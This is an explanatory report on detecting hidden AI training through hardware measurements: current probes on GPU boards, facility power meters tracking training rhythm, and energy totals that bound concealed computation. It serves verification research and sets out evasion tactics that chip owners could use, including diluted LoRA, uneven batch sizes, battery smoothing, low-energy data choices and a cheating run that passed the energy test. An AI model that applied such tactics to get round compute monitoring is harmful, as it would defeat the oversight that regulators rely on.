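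The added rule looks for the update directly. It takes any recording that the forests have labelled as inference and finds the quietest 20 thousandths of a second in it. The depth of the dip is

1 − (average strength in the quietest moment / median strength over the recording).

In diluted LoRA the typical dip depth was 0.68, meaning that the signal lost about two thirds of its strength. Idle moments produce deep dips too, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kilohertz. An idle chip fails this condition because its current is mostly high-frequency noise. With the rule, detection of diluted LoRA rose from 48–88 percent to at least 98 percent.

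That result is less certain than the others. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold using only honest recordings, but they designed the rule to counter the disguise that was beating their detector, and they did not test it against an owner who knew about the rule. On recordings kept out of the calibration, the rule also raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the detector. Continuous monitoring in five-second windows gives 17,280 verdicts a day for each board, so an increase of 2.5 points would mean about 430 extra false alarms a day on a board with an honest owner.

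### What the lost speed buys

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much the disguises reduced training throughput on four of the models. Diluted LoRA was 34 to 69 percent slower than undisguised full fine-tuning, and the other three disguises were 28 to 56 percent slower.

Chunking, throttling and dilution slow training but do almost nothing to hide it once the detector has been trained on a few disguises. Diluted LoRA is harder to detect, and without the added rule, between 12 and 52 percent of its five-second recordings would pass as permitted work. If each recording had a 52 percent chance of escaping detection, independently of the others, about one run in 700 would go undetected through ten recordings. The share could be higher, because a model that escapes once may be one that usually escapes.

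Diluted LoRA also slows training more than the figures suggest, because Gargiulo and Kulp used full fine-tuning as their baseline, and undisguised LoRA runs much faster than that. LoRA limits what the model can learn, so an owner who wanted to train a large model from scratch would have little use for it.

### What the probe adds to the counters

Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48–88 percent on diluted LoRA with the 43 percent that Rahman and Tajdari reported for counters. This comparison favors the probe, because only the evader in the counter study knew how the detector worked. Ordinary interleaving, which doesn't rely on such knowledge, is a fairer test. The counter-based detector caught 87 percent of it with that disguise held out, using 30-second windows, while the probe caught 99–100 percent in five seconds. The two studies used different models and programs, so the difference is only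 a rough guide, but sampling millions of times a second can resolve individual updates that sampling once a second cannot.

The more important advantage is that the owner cannot write to the instrument. The owner can change what the coil records only by changing the current, which means changing the computation and running it more slowly.

This holds only as long as the verifier can trust the installation. Someone has to make sure that the coil stays on the right cable, that nobody interferes with the recorder or the line connecting it to the coil, and that the board has no other power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp say that using such probes would need its own regulation and protection against tampering.

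Some legitimate engineering could also change the signal. Kukreja and colleagues propose merging the update into the backward pass, so that the chip updates each block of weights as soon as it has the gradient for it. This saves memory, and it cut the training step from 134 to 110 milliseconds, so developers have good reasons to use it besides hiding training. The backward pass would remain, but the separate quiet phase that the added rule depends on might disappear. When chips train on different parts of a batch, they must still combine their gradients first, so the method updates the weights in groups as the combined gradients arrive.

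Power smoothing is another example. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a second program that draws extra power whenever a training job's power use dips, without slowing the job. Gargiulo and Kulp tested neither technique, and a detector would need recordings of both before anyone relied on it.

### A check on the same type of card

All of the recordings came from one H200 NVL at a test facility run by Amodo Design, which rents out chips fitted with sensors. In November 2026, Kimpson published a further study that used the same type of card, also at Amodo, and the same model of coil. That study therefore provides little evidence about other chips, but it tests how well the detector works on another researcher's workloads.

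Kimpson first rebuilt the detector from the published recordings, using 25 figures and about 200,000 readings a second. It reached 90.8 percent accuracy, compared with the 97 percent originally reported. The slower sampling probably explains only a point or two of the gap, because accuracy fell little when Gargiulo and Kulp lowered the sampling rate of their own recordings. Differences in filtering and the choice of figures may account for the rest.

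He then applied the rebuilt detector to recordings of a much smaller model, with 168 million weights. The version trained on disguises flagged every recording of honest prompt reading as training, even though prompt reading was the only kind of inference in the original data. The version trained on honest work alone flagged only 2.4 percent of that prompt reading, but it missed every window of one hidden run, in which training ran as a second program alongside inference on the same chip. A verifier choosing between the two versions could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

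Kimpson's alternative, which checks a chip against recordings of its declared work, did better. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows under each of five kinds of disguise. Running continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. However, none of the disguises was adapted to the detector, and they did not include diluted LoRA.

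The method's weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the owner's chips. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 windows of permitted work, about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training raised the threshold so far that the monitor completely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work and still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. The verifier would have to supervise the reference recording and then test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

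One visit would not be enough either, because a short reference recorded on one day flagged, on average, 29 percent of the same text generation on other days. Kimpson recommends recording the reference over several sessions, which means more time inside the owner's building.

### One probe for every board

To cover every board in a training run of 10^26 operations on 60,000 chips, the verifier would need 60,000 probes. At 10 million readings a second and two bytes each, one board produces about 1.7 terabytes a day, and all 60,000 produce about 100 petabytes. Sampling 38,000 times a second reduces the total to about 400 terabytes a day. The verifier could instead compute the 30 figures beside the probe and discard the raw readings, leaving about half a million numbers a day for each board. It could not then re-examine old recordings for traces that the 30 figures leave out.

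Fitting probes to only a sample of boards would be cheaper, but the owner would know which boards had them and could run hidden work on the others, unless inspectors moved the probes without warning. Many large clusters would also need a different kind of sensor, because their chips sit on modules that plug straight into a shared circuit board, with no separate power cable to put a coil around.

Kimpson and colleagues expect that verifiers will rarely get this kind of access and will more likely meter the power supplied to a rack or a whole facility.

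## The rhythm of training in a facility's power

A meter on a building's supply cable records only the combined power of every chip, fan and disk inside. Kimpson and colleagues expect such a meter to take around ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the coil on a single board. At that rate, the optimizer update barely shows up because it lasts only a few hundredths of a second, but the iterations repeat slowly enough for the meter to pick up their rhythm.

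In October 2026, researchers published a detector that looks for this cadence and tested it against an owner who tries to hide the cadence. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so all their detection rates come from simulated power traces. The counter and board studies used real chips, but the rates in this section are predictions of what a facility meter would find.

### Why thousands of chips make the rhythm stronger

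When a meter adds up the power draw of many chips, their independent fluctuations partly cancel. The fluctuation in the total grows with the square root of the number of chips, so 10,000 chips fluctuating independently produce only about 100 times the fluctuation of one chip. If the chips rise and fall together, the total fluctuates 10,000 times as much as one chip. Chips answering different customers fluctuate almost independently, while chips in one large training run rise and fall together.

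Kimpson and colleagues measured a power swing of only 0.4 percent on a single Nvidia A100 drawing about 370 watts. Power swings much more in large runs. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes training jobs in which chips draw close to their rated maximum while computing and fall close to idle power while they exchange results. The team, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, had power readings from a production job. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 667 watts per H100 chip, including power supply losses, or about 67 megawatts for a run on 100,000 chips.

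A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation happens at each frequency. A steadily repeating cycle produces narrow peaks, called lines, at one frequency and its multiples. Training that runs one iteration per second has a line at 1 hertz (Hz). Inference has no such lines, because its irregular workload spreads the variation in power over many frequencies.

### The simulated data centre

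Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which the electrical engineers Ko and Zhu studied whether AI data centres could disturb the electricity grid. Ko and Zhu let each run repeat its cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, since reports of grid disturbances had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. They compared their traces with public ones only by eye, although researchers at Amazon's cloud business and Meta told them the behaviour matched their experience. Facility-scale recordings are proprietary, and *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026), a review of data-centre load models, concludes that nobody can confirm the signatures of real facilities without these recordings.

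The model is probably conservative in one respect. In the model, power falls by 30 percent during the exchange, much less than the fall to near idle that Choukse and colleagues describe, and a shallower dip produces a weaker line.

The inference half of the simulation has weaker support. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built a model from published accounts of how serving software schedules work, and they have not checked it against measured traces. They deliberately made it noisy by giving it the fluctuations of a single server group instead of the smoother total of many independent groups.

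The simulated site devotes 90 percent of its AI power to one main job and splits the rest between small training and fine-tuning runs. The main job is training on a site that breaks the rule and inference on one that follows it. Both versions include the small runs, so the detector has to ignore their weak lines. Ko and Zhu call the 90 percent share an educated estimate. The detector's task would be harder and less clearly defined if a site divided its power among several medium-sized runs.

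### Following a line that moves

The line is harder to find because its frequency changes with the speed of training. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports from production clusters in which such faults cut training speed by tens of percent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1 or 2 percent.

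A simple test adds up the power at each frequency over a five-minute recording and looks for a peak. In the simulations, it caught 98 percent of training when the rhythm was steady, 59 percent when the rhythm typically strayed by 0.1 Hz, and 23 percent when it strayed by 0.4 Hz. Detection fell because a straying rhythm spreads its power over many frequencies, leaving less at each one.

The new detector instead tracks the line as it drifts, using a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also look for faint, drifting tones. It cuts the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds and computes each slice's spectrum between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, divided into 23 narrow bands. It then compares each band with the median band of the same slice, so that a general rise in the building's power does not look like a line.

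A path through the recording picks one band in each slice. The detector scores a path by

V = (1/N) × (sum of L along the path − number of bands jumped),

where N is the number of slices and L is the natural logarithm of how many times stronger the chosen band is than the median band. The penalty for jumping reflects the fact that a real run changes pace gradually. A line that moves over by one band and stays there for a single slice has to be 2.7 times stronger in the new band to repay the jump. If it stays for five slices, 1.2 times is enough.

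There are about 10^49 possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, because at each slice it needs to store only the best path leading to each of the 23 bands. Every recording has a best path, even an innocent one, so the detector compares that path's score with a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 percent of simulated innocent windows exceed it. In one innocent example, the best path connected random peaks and scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

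When the owner made no attempt to hide training, the tracker caught every window until the rhythm strayed by more than 0.4 Hz, and it caught 96 percent at 1.5 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues compared it with an almost ideal test that uses the average spectrum of both kinds of site, which no real verifier would have. That test caught every window, so a better detector could improve on the tracker by at most 4 percentage points on undisguised training.

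### The meter this requires

The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Many ordinary meters would not meet this requirement. Choukse and colleagues mention that utilities compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which would be too long to show the cadence.

Averaging over a full second erases a one-second rhythm almost perfectly. Wherever the averaging starts, it takes in exactly one whole cycle, with all of its high part and all of its low part, so every reading comes out the same. For a rhythm of frequency f and an averaging time τ, the share of the swing that survives is

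|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

When power swings once per second (1 Hz), averaging over half a second leaves 64 percent of the swing, and averaging over one second removes it entirely. In the simulations, detection fell from 94 percent with half-second averaging to 32 percent with one-second averaging. The tracker still caught some runs whose rhythm was well away from 1 Hz.

Reading the meter too rarely distorts the rhythm. A meter read once a second records a 0.9 Hz rhythm as a 0.1 Hz drift, just as film can make a fast wheel appear to turn slowly. The detection rate at one reading a second was 33 percent.

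Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter has no filter, so a rhythm of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz, still inside the range the tracker searches. Many real meters filter out fast variations before sampling to prevent this kind of shift. With a sharp filter, the verifier would need about 3.4 readings a second.

The filter is useful because an unfiltered meter can record a fast oscillation as a slow one. The review of load models describes a 14.7 Hz oscillation from a data centre's backup power units that lasted about two hours. An unfiltered meter taking two readings a second would record any trace of it at 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the search range. At the 20 readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues used as their standard, it would appear at 5.3 Hz, outside that range. Even at that rate, a day's record is only about 1.7 million numbers, so saving data is a poor reason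 to choose the slowest meter that works.

The equipment between the chips and the meter should by itself do little to hide the rhythm of training. According to the same review, power supplies keep a facility's load from changing in less than about 50 milliseconds, a twentieth of a typical iteration. A supply network that happened to suppress frequencies close to the cadence would be the exception. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a network that removed half the swing barely changed detection, but one that removed 90 percent or more near 1 Hz cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent.

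### Eight disguises

The simulated owner knows the detector and its threshold, controls everything behind the meter, and cannot tamper with the meter. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of altering the work, each at several strengths. They ran four of them on an A100 to measure how much each one slowed the work.

| What the owner changes | Most five-minute windows hidden from the tracker | Measured cost |
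|---|---|---|
| Pauses of irregular length between iterations | 24% | 159% more time |
| A pace that drifts on purpose | 3% | 356% more time at the strength that best fooled the simpler tests |
| Amount of work in each iteration | 55% or 73%, depending on the form | No lost speed, but 267% or 93% more data |
| Iterations that slip early or late | None | Not measured |
| A different steady pace within the search range | None | Not measured |
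| Gentler rises and falls in power | None | Not measured |
| Extra work that partly fills the dips | None | Measured only together with irregular pauses |
| A smaller share of the site's power | None | Not measured |

Irregular pauses and uneven work each hid up to 88 percent of windows from the simpler tests, which look for a line at a fixed frequency. The tracker detected at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of the 46 settings that Kimpson and colleagues tried. Two of its three failures involved irregular pauses, and in those two the owner would need more than twice as long to train and would hide at most a quarter of the windows. The measured slowdown from idle time is consistent with the board-level losses, which also came from inserting or substituting work.

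The result for a smaller share of power is less reassuring than it looks, because when the simulated owner shrank the main run, the freed power went to other small training and fine-tuning runs, which have lines of their own. This differs from interleaving training with inference, which was among the hardest disguises to catch with counters and the board probe. In a separate test, the detectors did catch a run that made up half the load beside unrelated work.

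This measurement is most vulnerable to uneven work. The length of the computing phase depends on how much data the chips process before they update the model. If that amount varies enough between iterations, the exchanges no longer come at regular intervals and there is no line to follow. Mild variation hid at most 5 percent of windows, so the owner has to make some updates many times larger than others, which makes training less efficient.

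Kimpson and colleagues did not combine disguises, and an owner would be free to.

### Why uneven updates waste data

A gradient calculated from a batch of data is an estimate of the gradient that all the data would give. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise. Adding data helps a great deal at first, then less, and once the estimate is nearly exact more data adds almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this with a formula for the progress that one update makes, as a fraction of the most it could make:

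h(B) = B / (B + B_noise).

B is the batch size and B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is the size at which an update makes half the greatest possible progress. Kimpson and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 14 in their own small training runs, counting in units of the small batch that a chip processes in one pass. Their ordinary run used 8 units for each update, so

h(8) = 8/22 ≈ 0.36 and h(32) = 32/46 ≈ 0.70.

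An update on 32 units of data uses four times as much data as an ordinary update and makes 1.9 times the progress. Four ordinary updates on the same data would make 1.45 units of progress instead of 0.70, so the large update wastes more than half of its data.

Kimpson and colleagues tried two forms of uneven work. One includes a few enormous updates, which triple the average amount of data per update. To test it, they trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens and compared it with an ordinary run on the same data in the same order. The disguised run needed 267 percent more data to reach the same quality. The formula had predicted 163 percent, so it can indicate that the disguise requires more data but is a poor guide to how much more.

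The other form keeps the average update at its ordinary size and varies the updates around it. It hides 73 percent of windows, compared with 55, and needs less extra data, 93 percent. It still needs extra data because the curve flattens, so the larger updates gain less progress than the smaller ones lose. When Kimpson and colleagues retuned the training settings for both the honest and the disguised run, the extra data fell only to 81 percent.

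Whether a frontier developer would accept this much waste is uncertain. The waste depends on the size of the ordinary batch relative to the noise scale, and McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale grows as a model improves. For the form with enormous updates, the formula gives a waste of 184 percent when the noise scale equals the ordinary batch, but 53 percent when it is 16 times as large. An owner who normally trained with batches far below the noise scale would therefore waste less. However, developers have a reason to avoid such small batches, since large ones let them spread the work over more chips and finish sooner. A test on a much larger model would be more informative than further argument from the formula.

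### Watching for a whole day

A training run that escapes detection in 73 percent of five-minute windows is still caught in the rest, and the verifier gets 288 windows a day. The difficulty is combining the results without falsely accusing a site.

Kimpson and colleagues turn each window into a piece of evidence. They rank its score against 5,000 simulated innocent windows to find p, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. They then calculate

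e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the values of e together as the windows arrive. The verifier raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window in the middle of the innocent range has p = 0.5 and e = 0.71, so it shrinks the product. A window that beats all 5,000 innocent ones has e of about 35, and two of those are enough for an alarm.

The value of e averages 1 for innocent windows. If the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, so the verifier can keep watching indefinitely and stop at any time. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms, close to the intended rate of 0.1 percent.

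Within six hours, the test caught every run that used enormous updates. The balanced form, which keeps the average update at its ordinary size, was harder to detect. The test caught 44 percent of those runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day.

The test missed 26 of the 200 simulated runs (13 percent) over the day. For 25 of them the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would never catch them. Whether a run fell into this group depended on its cadence, which the simulation chose at random. An owner who knew how the detector worked would try to arrange a cadence that escapes it, but could not set the cadence freely because it also depends on the model, the chips and the network. The 87 percent detection rate is best read as an average over randomly chosen cadences, and detection could be much worse against an owner who chose well.

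The verifier could improve its detection too. The tracker scores only the best path. When Kimpson and colleagues instead added up the evidence from all possible paths, detection of single windows rose from 45 to 61 percent for enormous updates and from 28 to 36 percent for the balanced form, but they did not repeat the day-long test with this version. As with the counters, a verifier could store the readings to analyze with later detectors, and a disguised run that needs 93 percent more data would be recorded for nearly twice as long.

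### Innocent loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a persistent rhythm and cannot tell what produces it. To find out whether a more elaborate detector could, Kimpson and colleagues tried three classifiers. Two combined several measures of a trace's rhythm, including the tracker's own score, and the third was a random forest that worked from the shape of the power waveform. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. The researchers then tried five loads that were not training, or that went through the motions of training without changing a model:

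- a full training step whose result the chips discard
- a calculation of gradients with no update
- a non-AI program with a repeating cycle similar to training
- a power controller that oscillates
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

Every classifier flagged each of these loads as training in at least 97 percent of traces. A better algorithm could not fix this completely, because any detector that receives only the power record must flag two loads equally often if their records are the same. A faster meter would help distinguish some of these loads from training, but a chip that runs the whole training step and throws away the result would look the same as training even to the probe on the board.

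Honest owners could set off false alarms, because prompt-reading servers and overnight evaluations could produce a training-like rhythm for hours at a time. The 0.1 percent false-alarm rate doesn't protect them, since it assumes that false alarms are independent, and a nightly batch job with that rhythm would set off the test every night.

Some of these rhythms should be weaker, relative to the training signal, in larger clusters. The A100's power management produces a weak line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the card's load varies, and these frequencies are inside the tracker's search range. The controllers on separate cards are not synchronised, so the line should be about 100 times weaker relative to the training signal at 10,000 cards than on one card.

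For the others, Kimpson and colleagues suggest a practice from gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers list the lines that their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could make such a list for each building, but would need access to characterise the equipment. An owner who knew the list could also change a training run's cadence to match an entry.

An alarm is therefore a reason to ask what was running, and the verifier needs another way to check the answer. If the owner is allowed to do fine-tuning or small training runs at the site, even a correct alarm doesn't settle whether a run was too large, because a line doesn't show the run's size. Kimpson and colleagues suggest using total energy to estimate size, but add that it only weakly bounds the computation when the owner wants to mislead.

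### Runs that fall outside the search

The tracker's range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz covers iterations lasting 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Many ordinary runs have longer iterations. Choukse and colleagues report power swings that recur at intervals from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. The study of resonance in training clusters assumes iterations of 1 to 10 seconds. So a very large run could go undetected by the tracker without any disguise.

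Kimpson and colleagues exclude these runs from their claims and say that the verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies. It would then have to watch for longer. A 16-second slice contains fewer than two cycles of a 10-second rhythm, too few to determine its frequency, and a five-minute window would hold only five overlapping slices of 100 seconds. Longer windows seem acceptable because large runs last for weeks, but nobody has yet reported how well the tracker works with longer windows.

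An owner who slowed the updates to get below the range would have to put more data into each one, which again wastes data once the batch exceeds the noise scale.

Asynchronous training is a more fundamental way to evade detection, because the chips do not all wait for one another before each update and so share no rhythm. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a run whose rhythm drifted and slipped, as it might in asynchronous training, the three classifiers detected it 47, 59 and 100 percent of the time. Choukse and colleagues say that asynchronous methods have seen limited use because they sacrifice some accuracy and learn less reliably. They still urge developers to explore less synchronised training, and to overlap computing with communication, to reduce the strain on the grid.

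### Smoothing that the grid wants anyway

Power engineers see the rhythm of training as a hazard. Long transmission lines and neighbouring generators tend to swing at certain natural frequencies, many below 2.5 Hz, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation with a source of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. They expect the synchronised swing of large training jobs could be much greater. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, has raised the same concern.

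Ko and Zhu simulated seven 1-gigawatt data centres on a simplified model of the western North American grid. The grid's frequency swung by up to 0.2 Hz, and the effect was worst when the training cadence matched one of the grid's unstable frequencies. On a model of part of the eastern grid, reducing the power swings inside the data centres worked much better than adding damping to the generators. Utilities therefore have good reason to ask data centres to remove the signal that a verifier would look for. One type of limit that Choukse and colleagues describe applies to power variations between 0.1 and 20 Hz, which includes the tracker's whole range.

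The cheapest remedy to install is a filler program that runs useless calculations whenever the chips are idle. Choukse and colleagues built one that slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it occupied many of the computers' ordinary processors and wasted energy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a full training cluster.

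Nvidia's GB200 chips have a built-in version, a power floor that keeps a chip's consumption from falling below a set level while it is working. In a simulation based on a real training job, a floor at 90 percent of rated power raised energy use by 10.5 percent. The chips can also briefly exceed their rated power by 10 percent, so a swing of at least 20 percent of rated power remains possible. Choukse and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming, since it would not satisfy a utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts. The remaining swing helps a verifier, because the tracker compares the line with the rest of the spectrum and a smaller line can still stand out. In the simulations, partly filling the dips did not hide the training.

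A battery or bank of capacitors could remove the line altogether by evening out the swings, so that a meter on the grid side records a flat load. This is the only disguise in the study that neither slows training nor requires more data. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate energy storage large enough to do this, since it would erase any signal a passive meter could detect.

The store would need little capacity. If power swings by 67 megawatts and computing takes up 80 percent of a one-second cycle, the store would have to supply about 13 megawatts for 0.8 seconds, then absorb about 53 megawatts during the remaining 0.2 seconds. The energy supplied each cycle would be about 3 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of what an electric car's battery holds. The expense would come from the power electronics and from wear. A 90-day run at one iteration a second would put the store through nearly 8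 million cycles.

Existing battery installations do not completely flatten a facility's power draw. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites one battery manufacturer's deployment that cut power variability by 70 percent and describes the control of such systems as an open problem.

The verifier can still find the rhythm with a second meter, either between the store and the chips or on the store itself. Either placement is simple if the store serves a whole building or a row of racks.

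Choukse and colleagues, however, conclude that storage is best placed inside each rack, close to the equipment that converts the supply to direct current. The verifier would then have to meter inside the racks, which requires many more instruments and much more of the access that a facility meter was meant to avoid. Adding these meters once the racks are in service would probably require a costly refit, so it would be easier to agree on their position while utilities and data-centre builders are still settling their standards for smoothing.

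Energy storage changes when a building draws energy but not how much it draws in total, apart from losses in charging and discharging. A meter that records a flat line therefore still measures how much energy the chips have used.

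## How much hidden computation an energy total can exclude

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so the energy a building consumes limits how much computing could have happened inside it. If the owner declares an amount of work and the meter records more energy than that work needs, the chips were also doing something else. The verifier can conclude this without recognising training, and the owner cannot prevent it by breaking up the rhythm of a run or smoothing its power draw with batteries.

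In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, published in October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues, who built the tracker that looks for the rhythm of training, worked out how much hidden computation this limit can exclude. Most earlier research predicted the energy use of a known workload, which can now be done well. *TokenJoule* (2026), a model of the energy that language models use, predicted the consumption of known training and inference runs on one to eight Nvidia A100 chips with average errors of 3 to 7 percent. A verifier has to infer the workload from the energy, and the owner may be choosing the workload to mislead them.

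### Why an operation has no fixed price

A chip's power draw has two parts:

P = r × F + P₀.

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the overhead power that the chip and its cooling draw whether or not the chip is computing. The value of r varies widely, which makes the verifier's task harder. A circuit uses energy when its transistors switch, so r depends on how many of them switch per operation and at what voltage.

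The team measured r on one A100 by multiplying matrices of the same size in 60 ways, combining five number formats, six kinds of data and two arrangements of the data in memory. Because they could not control the chip's clock, and therefore its voltage, they took the last figure below from device physics.

| What the owner can change | Why it changes the energy per operation | Highest cost divided by lowest |
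|---|---|---|
| Number format | Shorter numbers need less circuitry | 13.5 |
| Data values | Energy depends on how many bits flip from one number to the next | 1.88 |
| Location of the data | Fetching from main memory takes more energy than fetching from memory on the chip | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate) |

The lowest-energy combination, 8-bit integers that were all zero, used 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The highest-energy combination, 32-bit numbers in a pattern that flipped every bit each time, used 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much. Where the data was stored mattered little because multiplying matrices takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched. The team expects it to matter much more for work limited by memory speed, such as the optimizer update.

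The effect of data values is the least obvious, but other researchers have found it too. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers in the matrices and saw power vary by up to 67 percent. In the 67 percent case, random numbers also made the chip about 4 percent slower than repeated ones, so each operation used roughly 74 percent more energy. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews this evidence and a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues, in which power changed by nearly 40 percent while the running time stayed the same. Timing measurements might therefore not reveal that an owner had chosen data to reduce energy use.

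### One total, many workloads

Suppose the meter shows that a chip used 200 joules on computing. The chip may have performed 100 trillion operations at 2 picojoules each or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each. The meter can't distinguish the two because it records only total energy, and the energy per operation depends on the number format, data and voltage, which the owner chooses.

If the energy per operation and the overhead can both change freely from moment to moment, a continuous power record gives no more information about the number of operations than the total energy does. Real chips are more constrained, because they can change power only so fast and their built-in software sets the clock by its own rules. The team think a verifier who modelled these limits could learn more from the full record, but they leave that for later work.

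They instead ask how much hidden work an energy total could conceal in the worst case. They assume that the owner cannot tamper with the meter and that the declared work really ran, but that the owner controls everything else. The verifier needs some other way to confirm that the declared work ran, because a power meter cannot show this.

### Deriving the bound

The bound, β, is the largest amount of hidden work that the energy total cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the period if it ran only declared work at full speed. The derivation uses these quantities:

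- **C_max** is that full-speed capacity, in operations.
- **h** is the share of C_max that the declared work takes up.
- **r_hi** and **r_lo** are the highest and lowest energy costs per declared operation that the verifier has to allow for.
- **r_hid** is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.
- **ΔE** is the difference between the most and the least energy that overhead might have used.
- **γ** is the chip's peak speed on hidden work divided by its peak speed on declared work.

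The metered total includes the energy used by declared work, any hidden work and overhead. An honest owner could have used as much as r_hi on every declared operation and had the highest possible overhead, so the verifier has grounds for an alarm only when the total exceeds that amount. An unexpectedly low total is not suspicious, because hidden work can only add energy.

A dishonest owner runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, at r_lo, and keeps the overhead at its minimum. This frees (r_hi − r_lo) joules for each declared operation, plus ΔE. Spending all of it on hidden operations at the lowest price buys

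((r_hi − r_lo) × h × C_max + ΔE) / r_hid

hidden operations. Dividing by C_max gives the energy cap:

energy cap = h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_hid + ΔE / (r_hid × C_max).

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, so the hidden work can have at most the rest:

capacity cap = (1 − h) × γ.

Hidden work has to fit under both caps, so β is the smaller of the two.

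For example, suppose declared work takes up half of the chip's capacity and costs between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation. Hidden work costs 0.8 units, and the uncertainty about overhead is worth 0.05 of capacity. The energy cap is

0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.30.

If hidden operations run at the same speed as declared ones, the capacity cap is 0.5, so energy is the tighter limit and β is 0.30. The owner could hide 60 percent as much work as it declared.

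As the chip does more declared work, the owner has more energy to divert but less time to use it, so the energy cap rises and the capacity cap falls. In this example, the energy cap is only 0.10 at h = 0.1, and the capacity cap is 0.10 at h = 0.9. The caps meet at about h = 0.63, where β reaches its highest value of 0.37. Since the owner decides how busy the chip is, the verifier can only rely on this worst case.

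### What the measurements give

To find β for a real chip, the team assumed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, as most AI work does, and that the verifier could confirm this. That check narrows the possible energy figure for the declared work from the 25-fold range above to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

The energy used by hidden work was measured in ten-second windows, each containing a fixed burst of declared work, with hidden work added in steps. Energy rose linearly, by 0.53 picojoules per extra 8-bit operation. The figure used was 0.51, the lower end of the confidence interval. Dividing the chip's total energy by its total operations would have given a figure about 50% higher, because it would have included power that the chip draws even without the hidden work.

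They then measured the overhead 25 times with the chip idle in different states. The chip drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. With a 5 percent allowance for error in the chip's energy counter, the uncertainty in the overhead was 41.2 watts.

The A100's published peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and twice that with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The energy cap is then

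h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26.

It meets the capacity cap, 2 × (1 − h), at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit operations run faster than the 16-bit ones that define the chip's capacity. So in the worst case, the meter and the format check together cannot rule out that the hidden operations outnumber those the chip could have performed if it had done only declared work.

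Some of these choices favour the owner. The A100 did not reach its published peak speeds in the team's tests, and the worst case is 0.91 with the speeds they measured. It is 0.66 if the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers. The 0.66 figure matters more for rules on training, because the team think a hidden frontier run would very likely use a 16-bit format and do not think training a frontier model from scratch in 8-bit integers is viable.

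### A cheating run that passed the test

The team calculated the figure of 1.16 by assuming that the owner can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, but they do not show that any real schedule does this. They therefore also built an attack and ran it on another A100.

The honest run performed a set number of 16-bit operations on data that took a lot of energy to process, then sat idle for the rest of a ten-second window. The cheating run performed the same number of operations on data that took less energy to process, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. It passed if its energy stayed below the honest runs' average plus three standard deviations.

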